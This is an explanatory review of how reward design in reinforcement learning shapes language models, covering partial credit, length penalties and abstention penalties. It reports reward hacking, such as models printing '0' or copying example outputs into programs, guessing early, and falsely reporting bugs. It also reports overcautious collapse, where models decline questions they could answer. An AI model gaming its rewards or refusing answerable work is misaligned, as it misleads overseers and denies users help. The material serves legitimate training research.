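|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logically consistent steps | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Results reached, one total per answer | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Results reached, credited to each part of the answer | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Rewarding each part of an answer for the results it added worked best on the longer problems. Rewarding logical consistency did worse than rewarding only the final answer at every problem length. A model can write many valid steps that bring it no closer to the solution.

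Because failed answers keep their credit, this reward is outside the class that Ng and colleagues proved safe. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy can always reach the goal, the best policies under their reward are the same as under an all-or-nothing reward. If no policy can, partial credit can favour an approach that never succeeds. Suppose a list has ten results, the last of which is the goal. A cautious approach always reaches eight results but never the last, while a bolder approach reaches all ten half the time and only two otherwise. If these are the only approaches available, partial credit favours the cautious one, which earns eight credits against an average of six.

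The method also helped on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. With answers limited to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model solved none at first, so all its reward came from intermediate results. It still learned to solve some of the problems when the researchers later allowed 16,000 tokens, and it did better than a model trained with the strongest rival method, which starts the model partway through a worked solution.

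Training with a limit of 8,000 tokens worked less well. The model began to stop reasoning early and guess the final answer. Fu and colleagues think this happened because success within the limit was now possible but difficult, which put pressure on the model to finish quickly. Their reward may have added to this pressure, since a lucky guess earns full credit for all the steps it skips.

The advantage was small and inconsistent on easier problems. After training on another collection of mathematics problems, the model solved 45.9% of held-out problems, compared with 44.1% under ordinary group-relative training. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it solved 53.5%, compared with 56.0% under ordinary training.

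In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) rewarded failed answers according to how far they got before their first error. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer earned half the fraction of its steps that came before the error. A judge model from the researchers' own company estimated that fraction. An answer that went wrong at the seventh of ten steps would earn about 0.3.

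To check whether the judge found real errors, the researchers had the model restart 800 failed answers from just before and just after the step the judge had picked. The model solved the problem 13.3% of the time when it restarted before the step and 6.9% when it restarted after it. Including a randomly chosen step instead made no such difference. The judge's picks were therefore relevant to success, at least on average.

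The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. Between 42% and 51% of groups had no correct answer, so step credit gave the model a signal that it would otherwise have missed. But accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 75.7% with step credit and to 75.3% without it, a difference of 0.4 points that could easily be chance. On the hardest problems in that test, the figures were 52.1% and 50.6%, which is also inconclusive.

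The evidence that rewarding more basic progress helps is even weaker. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small model to write working and secure programs. The part of the reward for working code was 0.2 for valid syntax, rising to 0.4 if the program ran without an error and 0.6 if it printed anything. The remaining 0.4 depended on passing tests. In a trial with 20 problems, the best version wrote valid code for 60%, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other versions wrote valid code less often than the original model. The study did not compare this scale with an all-or-nothing reward under the same conditions, so it cannot show that partial credit caused the one success.

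### Credit that needs no attempt

The size of the credit does not explain these differences, since Agnihotri and Kapoor gave up to 0.5 for failure without any obvious loss and the Lua runs gave only 0.2. The form of the easiest answer that earns the credit matters more.

| Credit for | Easiest way to earn it |
|---|---|
| Running without an error | Print "0" for every problem |
| Passing the example tests in the prompt | Copy their expected outputs into the program |
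| Logically consistent steps | Write true statements, whether or not they help |
| Steps before the first error | Make no mistakes, possibly by avoiding the difficult part |
| Results from a hidden solution | Find some of those results |

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried the credit in the second row, and the models often learned to write the example answers directly into their programs. Unlike the credit for running, this credit depended on the problem, but the prompt contained everything the model needed to earn it. A hidden solution prevents this because the model has to work out the intermediate results itself.

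An engineer can test for the simplest version of this weakness by submitting the same stub for every problem. If the stub earns about as much as typical honest attempts, the model is likely to learn to submit it. Printing "0" earns 0.6 for the functional part under the security pilot's scale. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of a syntax error would have to pass 60% of the tests on average to match that.

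The credit for steps before the first error may create a subtler version of the problem. On hard problems, failed answers had an average progress score of 0.51, worth about 0.26 in reward. If the model could get a perfect progress score, worth 0.5, by writing a few correct lines and stopping, it would earn more reward that way than by an honest attempt on any problem it solved less than about a third of the time. It is unclear whether the judge would give such an answer a perfect score. The model had not begun to stop early, since its test answers averaged 921 tokens after training and 837 before. But the run lasted only 50 steps, and the Lua models trained for far longer.

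Even a credit that is easy to earn can be harmless if every failure receives it. If crashing programs had also earned 0.2, the credit would have been a plain reward floor, which group-relative training cancels out. The harm came from rewarding failed programs that ran more than those that crashed, because avoiding a crash was much easier than solving the problem.

### Penalties for long wrong answers

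Engineers often create such a difference when they try to make models more concise. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which is expensive, so some training methods subtract a small amount from the reward for each token. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, a short wrong response earns more than a long one.

Suppose four answers have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. A correct answer earns 1 whatever its length, and a wrong answer loses 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens. The table shows each answer's advantage if all four are wrong and if only the 3,000-token answer is correct.

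| Length | All four wrong | 3,000-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.34 | −0.55 |
| 2,000 | +0.45 | −0.57 |
| 3,000 | −0.45 | +1.73 |
| 4,000 | −1.34 | −0.61 |

When one answer is correct, the length penalty hardly matters. When all are wrong, they differ only in length, and training reinforces the shortest one almost as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller would not change the middle column. Hard problems produce the most all-wrong groups, so the model learns to spend the least time on them, even though they need the most.

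Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, argue that this can ruin a model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 and a bonus for short correct answers. Some runs also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

| Weight on the length of wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
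|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, run 1 | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, run 2 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a non-zero weight collapsed, with much shorter answers and sharply lower accuracy. With a flat reward for wrong answers, one of two runs kept most of its accuracy while using less than half as many tokens. Lee and colleagues conclude that a flat reward for failure is necessary for stable training but not sufficient. When the reward is flat, a group of all-wrong answers produces no update, so the answers are wasted but the model does not learn to fail faster.

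Their explanation is partly wrong about the mathematics. Dividing by the spread keeps every advantage in a group of 16 below about 3.9, which contradicts their claim that advantages can grow without limit when wrong answers have nearly equal lengths. The problem is that the advantages don't shrink as the differences in length become trivial.

The experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of the weight, all three would still collapse one time in eight. The formula printed for these three runs also subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the opposite of what the explanation requires. Either the formula contains a sign error or something else caused the collapse. Another configuration in the study does subtract a length penalty from every answer, as the explanation requires, and Lee and colleagues report that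 such methods consistently collapsed.

A run with a flat reward for failure collapsed, probably because of the bonus for short correct answers. When all 16 answers are correct, length again determines which ones training reinforces, and the model can learn to write too little. Lee and colleagues therefore propose keeping the reward flat for wrong answers, comparing the length of correct answers with the model's recent average, and reducing the bonus when accuracy falls. On MATH-500, this cut token use by 62% and kept accuracy close to the original model's.

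## Training runs that pay language models for not answering

In the Lua experiments, any program that ran earned a small credit, which unintentionally let a model score points without trying to solve the problem. Other training methods deliberately encourage opting out by deducting points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know." Declining is then often the best choice, so a model that declines many questions has not necessarily given up.

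### A penalty for wrong answers

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates.

They argue that such errors persist partly because of how most tests score answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by declining. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure scores higher than the one that admits it. Developers who train models to do well on these tests may be training them to guess.

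Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising uncertainty, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others. One way to do this is to give 1 point for a correct answer, take away λ points for a wrong one and give 0 for declining. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, its expected score is p − λ(1 − p). This is above 0 when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

Computer scientists call this threshold Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The table applies it to a question that a model answers correctly 70% of the time.

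| Penalty λ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −0.65 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

Under this rule, a model gives up when it declines a question that it could answer accurately enough to score higher by trying. With λ = 4.5, a model that declines the question in the table saves 0.65 points on average, so it has not given up. A model that declines a question it would get right 95% of the time has given up, because it forgoes 0.73 points on average.

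### Training that reduced false answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this rule with λ = 1 in group-relative training. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, which answered factual questions using retrieved documents. The next table shows its results on CRAG, one of four test sets. The two-level reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

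| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Penalty rule | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-level reward, the penalty rule halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by 3.7 percentage points, which is a net gain at λ = 1. If both trained models had the same knowledge, the one with the two-level reward answered an extra 24% of the questions and got only about 16% of those right, far below the 50% needed for those answers to raise its score.

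Declining the vast majority of questions can be reasonable. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Qwen2.5-7B without documents declined 91% of questions after training with the penalty rule. After training with the two-level reward instead, it answered nearly all of them and got 13% right.

The arithmetic of group-relative training helps explain why declining did not spread to every question. Declining earns 0, so it beats the group's average only if wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In groups that included refusals, declining became more common during training if the other responses were all wrong, and less common if at least one was correct.

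In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) strengthen this effect by adding 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage for declining, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among a group's attempts. If one attempt in five is correct, declining gains 0.6, and if four in five are correct, it loses 0.6. The break-even point stays at one half because the adjustment always has the same sign as the advantage it changes. When they put the adjustment into the reward instead, it raised the group's average on hard questions and weakened the signal from the rare correct answers. Accuracy was then 0.76 points lower than under the plain penalty rule.

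Llama-3.1-8B reached 72.6% accuracy with the final method and 72.7% under the plain rule, which shows that models can keep answering under such rewards. On a measure that counts both missed and unnecessary refusals, the adjustment did better on 17 of 31 test sets. That could easily be chance, so the results don't show that the adjustment improves on TruthRL. They also come from a single run with 656 training questions, and another language model judged the answers.

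### How hard questions can stop a model from answering easy ones

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that the penalty rule can also make a model decline questions it knows. Suppose λ = 4.5 and one fifth of the training questions are easy. The model gets 95% of the easy questions right and 25% of the hard ones. Answering then has an expected score of 0.725 on an easy question and −3.125 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.145 per question. Declining everything scores 0, which is still better than answering everything, at an average of −2.355.

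All questions share one network, so learning to decline hard questions can also make the model decline easy ones. If the model had a separate adjustable number for each question, training would find a policy close to the best one. In the simplest case of sharing, a single number sets the probability of answering any question. Because the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, training lowers this number until the model declines almost everything.

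The usual penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the KL penalty, should limit such drift. Let v = log(a/(1 − a)) be the log-odds of answering, v₀ its original value, m the average score for answering and β the weight of the penalty. The total push on v is

a(1 − a)·[m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward's push and the penalty's pull back, so both weaken as a approaches zero. The next table follows a model that originally answers 88% of the time, with m = −2.355 and β = 0.05.

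| Probability of answering | Push towards declining | Pull back to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.249 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.589 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |

The KL penalty's pull toward answering slowly gains on the reward's push away from it, but the two would balance only when the chance of answering was below one in a billion billion. The penalty stays finite even for a model that never answers. If it compared the trained and reference models in the opposite direction, it would grow without limit as answers became rarer, so it would keep the model answering at least occasionally.

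A developer who watched only the reward curve would see steady progress and little sign that the model was learning to decline everything. In the example, declining everything achieves 2.355 of the possible 2.5 points of improvement, or 94%. Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the average reward rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time.

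Group-relative training can add another distortion. Once answers are rare, most groups of eight contain at most one answer among the refusals. Because the method divides by the spread of rewards, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty's size. This lowers the break-even accuracy from 82% to 50%. Training then favors answering a question the model gets right 60% of the time, although each answer loses 1.2 points on average. As answers become more common, the full penalty applies again, so on such questions the model settles at roughly one answer per group.

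### Models that stopped answering questions they knew

To test the theory on a real model, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with a threshold of 82%. They chose the questions so that answering all of them would lose points. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. It had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for declining, so the researchers could directly read its probability of answering. They used a training method that does not divide by the spread of rewards, which ruled out the distortion from rare answers.

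In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions held out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time on average. They sampled 256 forced answers per question at each check and could show with statistical confidence that, for at least 432 of the 500 questions, its accuracy stayed above the threshold throughout.

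In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions, so the losses on hard questions had caused the collapse. At the end of training, the reward's push on the collapsed models was zero on a test batch, and the KL penalty's push was almost zero. In the control at the same step, the reward's push was 108.

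These models had given up in the strict sense, because they could have answered the easy questions and earned more reward than by refusing. Incentives therefore do not explain the refusals. Training had made answers so rare that the model had almost no chance to learn that they were rewarded. When the probability of answering is 0.00002, more than 99.9% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals, which all earn 0.

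A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, partly recovered in the only run the researchers made with it. Its median probability on the easy questions began at about 0.56, fell to around 0.0001 by step 10 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 the model started answering again, and the median ended at 1.0, though the average probability was 0.65. The control for this model rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

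The theory predicts this late recovery. A model can slowly learn to separate easy questions from hard ones even while answering almost none of either. Once easy questions dominate its few remaining answers, the overall push reverses, but is very weak at first. The 1.5-billion-parameter models showed no recovery within 8,000 steps.

### School mathematics on both sides of the threshold

A model can also stop answering without a constructed mix of questions. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. When it answered, the model was right 70.1% of the time, so an average answer broke even at a penalty of

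λ* = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34.

They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties and tested it on 500 other problems. Before training, it declined 2% of them.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed to profit | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| λ*/4 = 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8λ* = 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25λ* = 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 4λ* = 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training, without exception. Some of these refusals may have been correct, because a problem with a true success rate of 80% would be solved eight times out of eight 17% of the time. But the model must have been able to answer many of these problems more than 90% of the time. As in Che and colleagues' experiment, the average question seems to have determined whether the model answered the easy ones.

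In the run at 1.25λ*, the model's accuracy started below the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile, yet it kept answering. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps. The model had apparently become better at mathematics, rather than just skipping hard problems, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in 40 steps in one of the runs at λ*/4, where the model hardly ever declined. In the two runs at 4λ*, accuracy reached 77% and 80%, short of the 90% needed, and the model stopped attempting problems by step 80.

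Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between two effects of training. If the guaranteed reward for not answering is higher than the average reward for an attempt, training makes attempts rarer, but the model also learns from the remaining attempts to succeed more often. If attempts are still common when its success rate becomes high enough for attempting to earn more on average than not answering, they recover. If attempts disappear first, the model has no way to improve.

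### Random pay with the same starting value

To test whether improvement determines the outcome, Bottman and Oblomkov needed a reward that started equally high but did not increase as the model improved. They used logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Claiming that it follows always earns a reward of b, even without a proof, so the model can safely bluff when the statement does not follow. On those puzzles, the correct verdict earns r only if the model also lists everything that does follow from the rules without a mistake.

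If the model produces a valid list with probability p, an honest attempt is worth pr on average, which is more than the bluff is worth when pr is greater than b. The abstention rule has the same structure. Adding λ to every score doesn't change which choice is best, and it makes declining worth λ, a correct answer worth 1 + λ and a wrong answer worth 0.

Some runs used a checker to decide whether each list was valid. Others used a lottery, which rewarded honest attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's original success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average reward rose as the model improved. The next table shows how often the model gave the honest verdict at the end of training, with p measured before training.

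| Puzzle difficulty | pr/b | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.80 | 0% (two seeds) | 0% |
| Two levels | 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| Two levels | 0.95 | 68–85% (four seeds) | 0–1% (four seeds) |
| Two levels | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Three levels | 0.92 | 20–47% (three seeds) | 0% (three seeds) |

At 0.95, the checked runs first fell to between 6% and 48% and then recovered. Their success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which lifted the current value of pr/b to about 1.06. All the lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, so the recovery depended on the possibility of improvement. The checked runs at 0.80 also collapsed, so this possibility helped only close to the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run a lottery for abstention, so the evidence that improvement also saved the mathematics run is less direct.

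The puzzles also support Che and colleagues' assumption that pressure spreads between questions. In the model for two-level puzzles, an update from puzzles whose statement does follow changed verdicts on the other puzzles about as much as an update from those other puzzles did. Collapsed models had stopped giving the honest verdict but still contained the information needed for it. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the network's internal activity before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, ranking a random pair correctly 92–99% of the time.

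### Generous first, then stricter

The race suggests a training schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer first rewards attempts enough that the model keeps making them and improves. The developer then cuts the reward once the model succeeds often enough for attempts to be worthwhile at the lower reward.

On the two-level puzzles, they trained one model for 100 steps at pr/b = 3 and then cut the ratio to 0.95, still calculated with the original value of p. The model stayed at least 89% honest, without the deep dip seen in runs that started at 0.95. In a second test, the first phase used the lottery, so the success rate did not rise. After the same cut, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

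The schedule helped more on the three-level puzzles, where the first phase paid only for valid proofs and valid lists and raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. Three runs then continued from this improved model, and all ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained with the same payment from the start. Because the three runs shared a starting model, they are not fully independent tests of the schedule.

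The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves. The mathematics model that reached 79% accuracy at λ*/4 could in principle bear a penalty of almost 3.8, compared with 2.34 at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

Rewarding attempts too heavily can cause the opposite error. In a similar task, two models judged whether programs contained bugs, and reporting a bug earned a reward only if the model gave an input that exposed it. Before training, the models recognized 80% and 74% of bug-free programs as correct. After training at a ratio of 3, they recognized only 45% and 52%, because the large reward for finding bugs also led them to report bugs that didn't exist.

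### Why TruthRL and TIAR avoided collapse

Che and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results do not contradict the successful runs. TruthRL and TIAR both use λ = 1, so the break-even point is already 50% and dividing by the spread does not move it. Their training questions may also have been easy enough, or the retrieved documents helpful enough, that the models could answer everything without losing points. Finally, a collapse could already be under way while the reward is still rising.

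The third reason does not fit these two studies well, because they measured correct answers as well as reward. Wei and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the second reason. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B got 35% of CRAG questions right after training that pushed it to answer nearly all of them, so always answering would have lost an average of about 0.3 points per question at λ = 1. But after training with the penalty rule, it answered 34% of the questions, and nearly three quarters of those answers were correct. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions, but the size of the loss may matter as well as its sign.

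| Questions and penalty | Average score for always answering | Share answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, λ = 2.9 | −0.2 | 94% |
| CRAG without documents, λ = 1 | −0.3 | 34%, mostly correctly |
| GSM8K, λ = 9.4 | −2.1 | At most 1% |
| Constructed mix, λ = 4.5 | About −2 | Almost none, until the 7B model's late recovery |

Collapse occurred with the large losses but not the small ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and training methods, and the race may have kept the first run from collapsing.

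Small average losses may be common. Che and colleagues report that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience, a public test that scores answers with λ = 1, when it appeared in 2025. But none of the models trained in these studies had more than 8 billion parameters. The most detailed evidence of collapse also comes from a single model family and from prompts that forced a choice between two tokens. Che and colleagues did not test models that can decline in their own words.

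### Deciding only when the model is in use

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline during training. The model must answer every question and also report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

The first term rewards correct answers with weight α. The rest is a *Brier score*, which rewards accurate confidence. If the answer has a chance q of being correct, the average reward changes with the reported confidence c at a rate of 2(q − c), so the best report is c = q. During training, the model always answers, so it keeps getting feedback on its accuracy. The developer withholds answers with reported confidence below λ/(1 + λ) only when the model is in use.

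Without the first term, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns 1 − q + q² on average. This is 0.79 when q is 30% but 0.91 when q is 10%, so the model could gain by answering hard questions worse and reporting low confidence. With α = 2 the average becomes 1 + q + q², which always rises with accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with correctness plus a Brier score, and found that both accuracy and confidence estimates improved.

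Qwen2.5-1.5B's initial confidence reports would have let it answer 47% of the easy questions in the same mix that had caused the collapse. After training with α = 2, that share rose to 78–81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98%, again in a single run. In these tests, a small added component calculated confidence from the network's internal state. It is unclear whether the method would work as well if the model had to state its confidence in words.

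A similar component can stop an answer partway through. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained one on finished solutions to predict, after every token, whether the final answer would be correct. The model stops when this estimate falls below the value of declining. Stopping happens only when the model is in use and does not change the model, so it cannot cause the kind of collapse that Che and colleagues observed.

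On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, the small model Phi-3-mini solved 16%. When the researchers set the threshold so that it abandoned 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point before or during the solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 43% without stopping. At the same abandonment rate, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method. The model usually stopped in the first half of a solution, which also saved computation.

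This rule can stop too early, because a solution that is going badly may recover. Suppose declining is worth 0.3 and the current chance of success is 25%, so the rule stops. Suppose also that the model, if it continued, would have an even chance of finding its mistake within a few lines, and that its chance of success would then be 50% if it found the mistake and zero if it didn't. If it waited and declined only when it hadn't found the mistake, it would average 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, not counting the extra computation. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting in their proofs. In their experiments, though, stopping as soon as the estimate fell too low did better than deciding at any fixed point they tried, so worthwhile recoveries were probably rare.
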